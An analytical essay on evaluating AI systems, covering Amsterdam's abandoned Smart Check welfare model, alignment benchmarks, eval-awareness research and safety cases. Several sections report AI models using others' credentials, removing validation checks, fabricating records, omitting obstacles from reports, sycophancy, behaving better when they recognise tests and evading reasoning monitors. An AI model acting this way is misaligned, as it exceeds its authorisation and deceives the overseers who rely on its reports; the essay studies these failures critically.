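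American agencies have struggled with duties much simpler than impact assessments, such as listing the AI systems they use, and an agency that can't list its systems is unlikely to assess them well. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked up to 220 agencies for the required lists of AI uses and found that nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, which the researchers could not have seen.

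### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam is the best test of what happens when a city takes assessment seriously. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Smart Check, a welfare model the city tried and dropped, and data on how the model treated real applicants. They told the story in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports published its statistics in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

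Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, as a national scandal was emerging over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. At the time, the city's caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes without warning. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would help it investigate fewer people and catch a larger share of faulty applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

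The city took extensive precautions with Smart Check. The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out nationality, gender, age and postal code. The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment, an ethics guide and a security scan. Under the plan, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

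In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It said that using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it took no further part.

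The low rate of fraud is a stronger argument than it may seem. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, so even if they had found every fraud, more than half of the people they flagged would not have been fraudsters. Investigators also look for honest mistakes, so some of those checks had a purpose. But the same calculation applies to the caseworkers, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to a model. The council's members were consistent about this. When the reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, about discrimination in the existing process, she replied that the council had always said it was discriminatory.

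The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against men and people with a migration background. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. Staff also measured the caseworkers' errors, which agencies seldom do, and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

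Whether a model is biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants with no serious problem who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
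| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That choice was reasonable, and it is the kind of decision Metcalf and colleagues have in mind, since the measure determined which group had suffered an impact. When two groups have different rates of faulty applications, improving the model on one of these measures usually makes it worse on another.

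To remove the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities, and did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. On the old data, this nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups, though full-time parents fared worse. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women, in ways that would be hard to detect.

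A live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in the month it was due to start. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but its selections were not noticeably better. Its bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

A plausible explanation for the excess of flags is that the city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which concerned faulty applications, and then used it on all applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Raising the cut-off score for a flag above 0.56 could have fixed this. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly.

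The accounts conflict on whether caseworkers also screened applications during the pilot. According to the version that MIT Technology Review published, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on caseworker figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The finding that it wrongly flagged some groups more than others doesn't depend on that comparison.

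In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said that continuing with a model that contained "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. Some staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

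Smart Check supports much of the defence of AIAs. Objections from affected people changed the design, and the first test exposed a serious bias before it could harm anyone. The city's openness also let outsiders check the results, although they had to trust the city to run their tests on the applicants' data, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier figures. The pilot then gave an elected politician the evidence he needed to stop the project.

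The case also supports the charge. The completed assessments and favourable reviews didn't prevent the pilot, and the council's most basic objection, that the city shouldn't be doing this at all, never got a proper answer. Staff could remove a variable that council members called unfair, but the process gave them no comparable way to respond to this objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, said afterwards that the many protocols had obscured political questions that nobody can put "into a checkbox", such as what kinds of profiling are justified.

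The city could have settled some of those questions before the pilot. Its elected council, for example, could have voted on how much bias it would tolerate and how far Smart Check had to outperform the caseworkers. Groot Wassink would then have had a standard to apply, and the staff who wanted another year would have known what they had to achieve. Instead, he had to decide after seeing the results whether they were bad enough to justify abandoning Smart Check.

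Officials last changed the project's public register entry in September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but still says that the model can judge which applications need investigation better than a member of staff, and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

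When Amsterdam ended the Smart Check project, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept because the city treated returning to a biased process as though it were not a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

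## Alignment evaluations

Amsterdam could test Smart Check by comparing its flags with what investigators found. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable findings to check against, because users may ask the model for almost anything and people often disagree about the right response. Alignment evaluations therefore rely on another standard, such as an answer key, users' votes, a written set of values or the developer's own rules.

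Suppose the benefits agency wants to use a language model to answer applicants' questions. One of the tenants asks whether she has to declare the three people she lives with. A good answer depends on whether one of them is her partner, which she hasn't mentioned. The agency would like to learn from published tests whether the model will handle such questions well.

### Answer keys, votes and surveys

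The simplest evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *TruthfulQA* (2022), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Its scoring is based on the norm that a model should say only what is true, which is easy to defend when the question has a factual answer.

Writing an answer key is harder for moral questions. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked models to judge whether people in short scenarios had acted wrongly. They took the longer scenarios from an online forum and kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed. This makes the labels fairly uncontroversial, but a high score shows only that a model agrees with people on questions where they already agree with each other.

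Other benchmarks rely on preferences. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This assumes that a good answer is one users prefer, but the tenant might well prefer a confident wrong answer to a question about her housemates. Researchers also compare a model's answers with opinion surveys, assuming the model should reflect the views of some population. If most people suspected tenants in shared houses of fraud, a model could score well by giving answers that express the same suspicion.

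Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* that none of these methods measures whether a particular user thinks a system acts on her values. They developed a 13-item questionnaire that does, and tested it on 607 people and then on another 259. Users judge whether the system seems to understand what matters to them and whether its actions reflect that. The questionnaire is useful when the user is also the person affected. But if the agency gave the assistant to its caseworkers, one of them could rate it highly because it shared his prejudice against the tenants.

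### Scoring against a written constitution

A constitution, in this context, is a written list of values or principles for a model to follow. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, rank models by how well they fit any constitution, without an answer key. People can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is kind, so there are no correct labels, and the models judge each other instead:

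1. Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution.
2. A judge model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and decides which fits better or declares a tie. It does this again with the answers in the opposite order. If it reverses its preference, the result counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model converts thousands of these verdicts into a table of trust, in which Tᵢⱼ is the share of model i's trust that goes to model j.
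4. Each model's score is the trust it receives, with more weight on the trust of high-scoring judges: tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ.

In a hypothetical case with two models, A assigns 80% of its trust to its own answers and 20% to B's, while B assigns 40% to A's and 60% to its own. A simple average would give A a score of 0.6. Under the formula, A's score must equal 0.8 times A's score plus 0.4 times B's score. Since the two scores sum to 1, A's score is two thirds. The formula gives A a higher score than the average does because it puts more weight on A's ratings, and A rates its own answers higher than B rates them.

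That weighting assumes that a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of fit. Chang and colleagues concede that this probably depends on the value, and that it may hold for kindness but not for plain speaking. A bias that the leading models share would also reinforce itself.

When Chang and colleagues tested the method by having people compare answers for kindness, the models disagreed with the people about as much as the people disagreed with each other. The method also ranked 15 models on a graduate-level science quiz without using the correct answers. Its ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, and the maximum possible is 105. This is impressive, but agreement among models may be better evidence of scientific accuracy than of kindness. The rankings also depend on the choice of questions. Grok 4 came fourth of five models for kindness on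 questions from an internet forum and second on questions that volunteers had put to a chatbot.

In this method, whoever writes the constitution sets the entire normative standard. Chang and colleagues wrote one constitution for universal kindness, one for conservatism and one for deep ecology, and the method can rank models by any of them. It measures only how well models fit a constitution on average and relative to each other. If every model were unkind, one would still rank first, so a high score can't show that a model is kind enough to deploy.

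### Behavioural tests in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a model and is usually published on release. The alignment tests often give the model tools and a long task, put a warning or restriction in its way, and record what it does. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

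The standard behind such tests is roughly that a model should do only what the people in charge of it have authorised and tell them truthfully what it did. This is a sensible minimum for a system with access to other people's accounts, but it protects the developer and the user more directly than anyone else. If the agency instructed its assistant to discourage tenants from applying, the assistant could follow its instructions and report accurately to the agency while treating the tenants badly.

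Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a post OpenAI published in December, describes two methods the company uses besides fixed tests. OpenAI observes models during training and use, and it gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were slowing them down, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search is good for showing that a failure is possible, but not for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter it.

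### From the model to the deployed system

The agency won't deploy a bare model. It will add instructions, documents, software and staff, and all of these affect what the tenant experiences. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, build an objection to current evaluations on this fact:

1. The behaviour of a deployed system, B, depends on the model M, the scaffolding S and the context C, or B = f(M, S, C). Scaffolding includes prompts, memory, tools and the user interface. Context includes the users, the task and the oversight.
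2. Two deployments of the same model can behave differently because S or C differs.
3. A score for the model alone is the same for both deployments.

Therefore, the score can't establish how either deployment will behave, unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

Their example is a medical assistant, but the agency's assistant would work the same way. One version passes the tenant's question straight to the model, which gives the general rule about households. Another has to ask about her relationship with her housemates first. Both use the same model, but only the second is likely to give her the right answer.

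Vishwarupe and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about alignment to state the level of evidence for it. The table applies their four levels to the agency's assistant.

| Level | What evaluators examine | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The effects of training | Did the developer train it to be honest? |
| Response | Outputs for fixed inputs | Does it state the household rule correctly? |
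| Interaction | A conversation with a user | Does it ask the tenant who she lives with? |
| Deployment | The system within an organisation | Can she correct her claim if it misleads her? |

The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how much S and C change behaviour. EigenBench provides some evidence on this. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and ranked all 25 combinations. The persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21%. These personas were meant to change the model's values, so an ordinary prompt would probably affect scores less. Even so, the agency would be unwise to rely on a score obtained with somebody else's prompt.

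### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what benchmarks measure by having two trained coders, neither of them an author, score 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction. A benchmark received 0 if it didn't measure an aspect, 1 if it measured it partially, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders worked separately and agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

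None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions or citing sources. Only one measured, even partially, whether users can control how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks focused on interaction but covered different parts of it. For instance, one tested whether a model remembers a user's safety needs, and another tested whether it asks for clarification.

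One benchmark drew its tasks from over a million logs of real conversations between people and chatbots, but it still scored only a single response to each task. A record of how the tenant and the assistant sorted out a misunderstanding would be of little use if the evaluator looked only at the final answer.

The audit's kappa of 0.87 shows that the coders applied the scoring rules consistently, but not that the rules covered the right things. The 16 benchmarks it examined also didn't include one that Tianyu Gao and colleagues had already published in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). That benchmark scores whether a model's citations support its statements, which is surely one way to help a user check an answer. The audit also omitted the agent tests in developers' system cards, so it supports a claim about influential public benchmarks, not about every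 alignment evaluation.

### The same prompt on different models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether scaffolding matters. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, and the other three instructed the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. Coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which prompt had produced it.

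The table gives the average score for helping the user to verify the answer, on the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for details | Plan and confirm | Help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the verification prompt, every Claude answer received the maximum score, but GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. An agency that saw the prompt work on Claude could wrongly assume that it would also work on a cheaper model.

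The study is small, with each average based on 12 transcripts. It also varied only the system prompt, with no real users or organisation around the model. The GPT-4o result is odd too, because the same paper includes a sample conversation in which GPT-4o does respond to such a prompt with a confidence level, its assumptions and ways to check them. The exact wording may matter a lot, which would support the general argument but make this result less reliable.

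Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing a single alignment score with a short profile. It would state the scaffolding and context of each test, list what was not measured, and limit the claim to the configurations tested. This is sensible and would take little work. But they treat evidence from a lower level as an upper bound on what a deployment can achieve, and their own experiment contradicts this. Claude scored 0.42 with a plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one, so a score for the model alone can underestimate what a deployment can achieve as well as overestimate it.

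### Models that recognise tests

Even tests of the complete system can give inaccurate results if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged in its December post that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. A new model may therefore recognise a test that its predecessor did not, which could lead OpenAI to overestimate or underestimate how often the new model will misbehave in real use.

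The direction of the error isn't obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings they came across during a task, both in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its belief about the test's purpose mattered. Models heeded warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

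*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from an outside test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when told the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it means that a score can make a model look better than it is in some tests and worse in others, so the agency couldn't correct scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

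In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that a developer can score only the behaviour it observes. Its scores therefore cannot distinguish a model that always follows the rules from one that follows them only when it expects to be checked, if the two behave identically whenever they are scored. They argue that training can make this problem worse, because the developer trains away the failures it detects and keeps those it misses, so each round selects for models that pass the evaluation.

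Suppose a model has 100 unwanted behaviors and the developer's tests can detect 60 of them. After the developer removes those 60, the model passes every test but still has the other 40. The model has improved, but its perfect score overstates by how much.

Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of cases to 0.4%. The model also mentioned being tested more often after training, in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%. Some of the reduction may therefore come from better recognition of tests. But mentions of testing rose by only about two percentage points, while covert actions fell by almost thirteen, so better recognition would explain most of the reduction only if the model often recognised tests without mentioning it.

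Baum and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone can't certify unconditional obedience, and that developers should make violations impossible where they can. The agency could do this by giving its assistant no access to payments, so that the assistant couldn't freeze one even if its alignment failed. Baum and colleagues take no position on whether training tends to produce unconditionally obedient models or secretly disobedient ones.

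### Whose values, and on what grounds

Even if the agency knew how its assistant would answer every applicant, it would still need a standard for good answers, and alignment researchers often say little about such standards.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) surveys 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations. It distinguishes the behaviour researchers want a model to show, such as less toxic language, from the normative concept, which is the values, norms or moral judgments that make the behaviour desirable. Researchers often left the normative concept unspecified or confused it with the behaviour. They seldom used any theory to justify their choices, and often didn't make clear whose judgments counted.

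The distinction matters for the agency's assistant. "Avoid offensive language" describes a behaviour. If a tenant swears about her landlord and the assistant refuses to continue, whether the refusal was right depends on why offensive language is bad and who might be offended. A test of how often the assistant tolerates swearing can't show whether it was right to refuse.

The survey's annotators assigned the behavioural targets from titles and abstracts, which may omit definitions given later in a paper, although Dönmez and Falenska read the papers on values, morality and culture closely. The survey also covers only one archive of papers on language technology. Other reviews had similar findings, however. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and called the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow".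 Hegemann and colleagues cite a third review, which found that 79% of 94 papers neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the real question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. For example, an agency that uses an AI assistant may want few fraudulent claims, while its caseworkers want short queues and a tenant wants an answer she can rely on. The assistant might serve two of them well and fail the third. Even with a clear definition of alignment, somebody has to decide how much each of them counts before a single alignment score can mean anything.

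### Why preferences and principles fall short

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that the usual ways of representing values are inadequate. Most methods rely on either preferences, such as votes on Chatbot Arena, or plain text, such as a constitution.

A record of preferences shows what people chose but not why. Someone may keep scrolling through a social media feed because she enjoys it or because she can't stop, and the data look the same. Because the record leaves out reasons, a disagreement about free speech also looks the same as one about ice cream. Economists can exclude choices that people make when addicted or misinformed, but they must first judge which influences on a choice are bad, and they can't get that judgment from the preferences.

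Text can state reasons, but it may not specify how to apply them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a model that must "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of help matters. If the developer then adds "but be safe", it is hard to predict how the two instructions will interact.

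Some researchers propose more structured "thick models of value". Such a model might count something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well and not just a means to something else. It might also connect a norm to the practice that gives it a purpose, or require a reason for thinking that a new value improves on an old one. In one early method, a chatbot interviews people about a difficult choice and records what they think deserves attention. When people are asked how a model should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, the method records considerations such as kindness and support instead of "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

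The criticism of preferences is convincing. The criticism of text is somewhat weaker, because people also interpret vague principles through precedent and discussion, and a constitution can include examples and priorities. The proposal is mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. It also lets whoever designs the model of value decide that a slogan isn't a real value, even when the person who wrote it meant what she wrote.

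A thick model of value can still lack the detail needed for a deployment standard. It might show that the tenant values being trusted and that a taxpayer values fairness. That would help the agency understand both, but it wouldn't determine how often the assistant may mislead a tenant before the agency should withdraw it.

### The case for thin standards

People with very different ways of life can share the minimal morality that Michael Walzer calls thin, which is an advantage of its leaving so much out. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls television pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He easily understood and sympathised with them, although he and the marchers might have disagreed about what a just society would look like.

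The argument for applying public reason to AI is that millions of people with different religions and politics use the same model. A developer that trained and tested the model by one detailed account of the good life would impose that account on everyone else. But a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist can each find reasons in their own beliefs to oppose lying and coercion. A rule against both is therefore the kind of principle public reason requires, while a complete moral theory probably isn't.

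Dönmez and Falenska suggest that the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality could supply a "moral floor" for AI systems, with constraints against serious harm, deception and coercion. Developers could adapt a model to a country's manners or a user's tastes as long as it still met these constraints.

This is a good defence of using thin standards to prohibit deployment. If tests showed that the agency's assistant regularly lied to applicants about their rights, people could reject it without a theory of the good life. It is a weaker defence of using thin standards to justify deployment, since an honest assistant could still be useless. People may also agree that an assistant should be honest but disagree about what counts as honest in a particular case. An assistant that calls a weak appeal "promising" might be lying, or it might be encouraging an anxious tenant to use a right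 she has.

Testers also need a pass mark, because no language model will be free of false statements. People can agree on a prohibition without agreeing on a pass mark, so a developer who chooses one must defend it to people who accept the prohibition and want a different one.

### Fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose a way to get from shared ground to more specific rules. They reject two common accounts of alignment, one that an aligned system follows human intentions and the other that it is helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither account gives enough guidance when a system affects several people with conflicting interests, or shows why those people should accept how the system treats them.

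On one account, the people a system affects have claims about how it should behave, and alignment means treating those claims fairly. Since people disagree about values, no one group may impose its own. Instead, each kind of system should follow principles produced by a fair process. Principles for a medical assistant may differ from those for a tutor, because different people have different things at stake.

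For the agency's assistant, a fair process would have to include tenants as well as caseworkers and taxpayers. It might produce the principle that the assistant must never infer a relationship from a shared address without asking. An assistant that broke this principle would be misaligned even if its users were happy with it and it followed the agency's instructions exactly. Testing against such principles is clearly better than considering only the developer and the user.

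The proposal doesn't by itself determine whether to deploy an assistant. It identifies the principles to test against, but if an assistant followed them in 97% of conversations, the agency would still have to decide whether that was enough and whether its telephone helpline did better. The participants in the fair process could settle these questions too, by agreeing on a pass mark and what to compare the assistant with. The process would then produce a verdict, but it would depend on the participants' authority to decide for everyone else. Gabriel and Keeling's account also needs a test for whether a process is fair, and people who disagree about justice may disagree about that test.

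### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has regretted one release and cancelled another. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had performed well in most automated tests, and a small sample of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to rely on the favourable results over its testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

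The failure illustrates what Edelman and colleagues say about preferences. For the update, OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People give a thumbs-up to flattery as well as good advice, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them. The sample of users then preferred the new model, perhaps for the same reason. The test therefore shared a weakness with the training and was unlikely to detect the problem.

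The update violated a rule against sycophancy that OpenAI had already published in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The rule lacked detail but was good enough for this case, since hardly anyone defended the update once it was in use. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule that failing one would stop the release. Afterwards, it promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the other measurements looked good.

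In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and authorisation. OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't met its safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the decision | Good test results and user ratings; doubts among expert testers | Worse results than its predecessor on alignment tests |
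| Decision | Release, then withdrawal from the third day | No release |
| Standard made public | A written rule against sycophancy | Two criteria: staying within authorisation and reporting accurately |
| Pass mark made public | None | None |

Researchers welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is apt, except that regulators publish how quickly a car must stop. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

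OpenAI's next release makes the standard harder to infer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the omissions in its reports, which sound close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to thezvi, the new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The regression in reporting may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have relied on its stronger safeguards to make up for it. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or was judged by a different one.

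## Safety cases, ethics assurance cases and human capability as a standard

Outsiders could have judged the release of GPT-6.2 Astra more easily if OpenAI had published, before testing the model, the claim that the tests had to support. The safety case is the best established method that starts with such a claim. It has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

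Suppose a local council wants to install an AI assistant in the homes of 1,000 older people who live alone and have mild memory loss. The assistant runs on a speaker. It reminds people to take their tablets, answers questions, chats, and calls a relative if something seems wrong. One of the 1,000 is Ruth, who is 84.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case breaks a top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true. It gives evidence for each sub-claim and lists the assumptions on which the argument depends. Reviewers look for missing sub-claims, weak evidence and false assumptions.

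A small safety case for the council's assistant might cover only the danger that it tells people to take tablets they have already taken. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Wrong reminders will seriously harm at most one of the 1,000 users a year, on average |
| Sub-claim 1 | At most 1 reminder in 10,000 tells a user to repeat a dose |
| Sub-claim 2 | Users notice 95% of these mistakes and ignore them |
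| Sub-claim 3 | At most 10% of double doses do serious harm |
| Evidence | Software tests for the first, a year's pilot in 50 homes for the second, a pharmacist's review of prescriptions for the third |
| Assumptions | Three reminders per user a day; correct prescription records; no change to the model |

The assistant would give 1,000 × 3 × 365 = 1,095,000 reminders a year. If the sub-claims are true, the expected number of serious harms is at most:

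1,095,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.55

The top claim therefore follows. But people with memory loss may be bad at noticing that they have already taken a tablet. If they notice only half the mistakes, the bound rises to about 5.5 serious harms a year, and the case no longer supports the claim.

The pilot can't settle this. Fifty homes would receive about 55,000 reminders in a year, and if the first sub-claim is true, only five or six would be wrong, which is too few to estimate a 95% success rate. The council would have to test people's reactions another way, perhaps by staging wrong reminders with harmless tablets and the users' consent. Writing out the argument exposed this problem, which a favourable average score for the assistant could have hidden.

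Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the council is 95% sure of each of the three, it may be only 85% sure that all of them are true. With 50 sub-claims, even 99% confidence in each guarantees only 50% confidence that all are true, so a long safety case needs either very strong evidence or a conclusion that still holds if some sub-claims are false.

### Where "acceptably safe" comes from

Nothing in the sketch supports the limit of one serious harm a year. If a councillor thinks the limit should be one in ten years, the same argument and evidence fail, because 0.55 a year is more than 0.1. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk", so whoever writes a safety case has to take the limit of acceptable risk from somewhere else, such as HSE's figures and its ALARP principle.

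This dependence does little harm when a regulator has set the standard and can reject the case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case.

Frontier models complicate the division of labour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines "developer" to exclude companies that build products on other developers' models. If the council's supplier had built the assistant on a frontier model, the model developer's safety case might show that the model wouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but it would not cover Ruth's tablets, so the supplier or the council would need to write another case for them.

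### Writing the conclusion first

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with the death of all 14 people on board, bears out her warning. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

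According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for those launches, thinks AI companies need redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. He also thinks new rules won't be enough without a change of culture. The Nimrod case supports his view on culture, since BAE Systems did the required paperwork and missed the danger.

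Still, a claim stated in advance gives a critic something definite to refute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators working with OpenAI, will assess four such claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. The fourth is much harder to test, because an evaluator can't easily count the attempts that nobody detected.

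Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms should make it fairly difficult to hide a failed claim. Even if all four claims are true, they don't establish that a model is fit for release, since a model that never subverts its developer could still give Ruth bad advice.

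### OpenAI's safety cases

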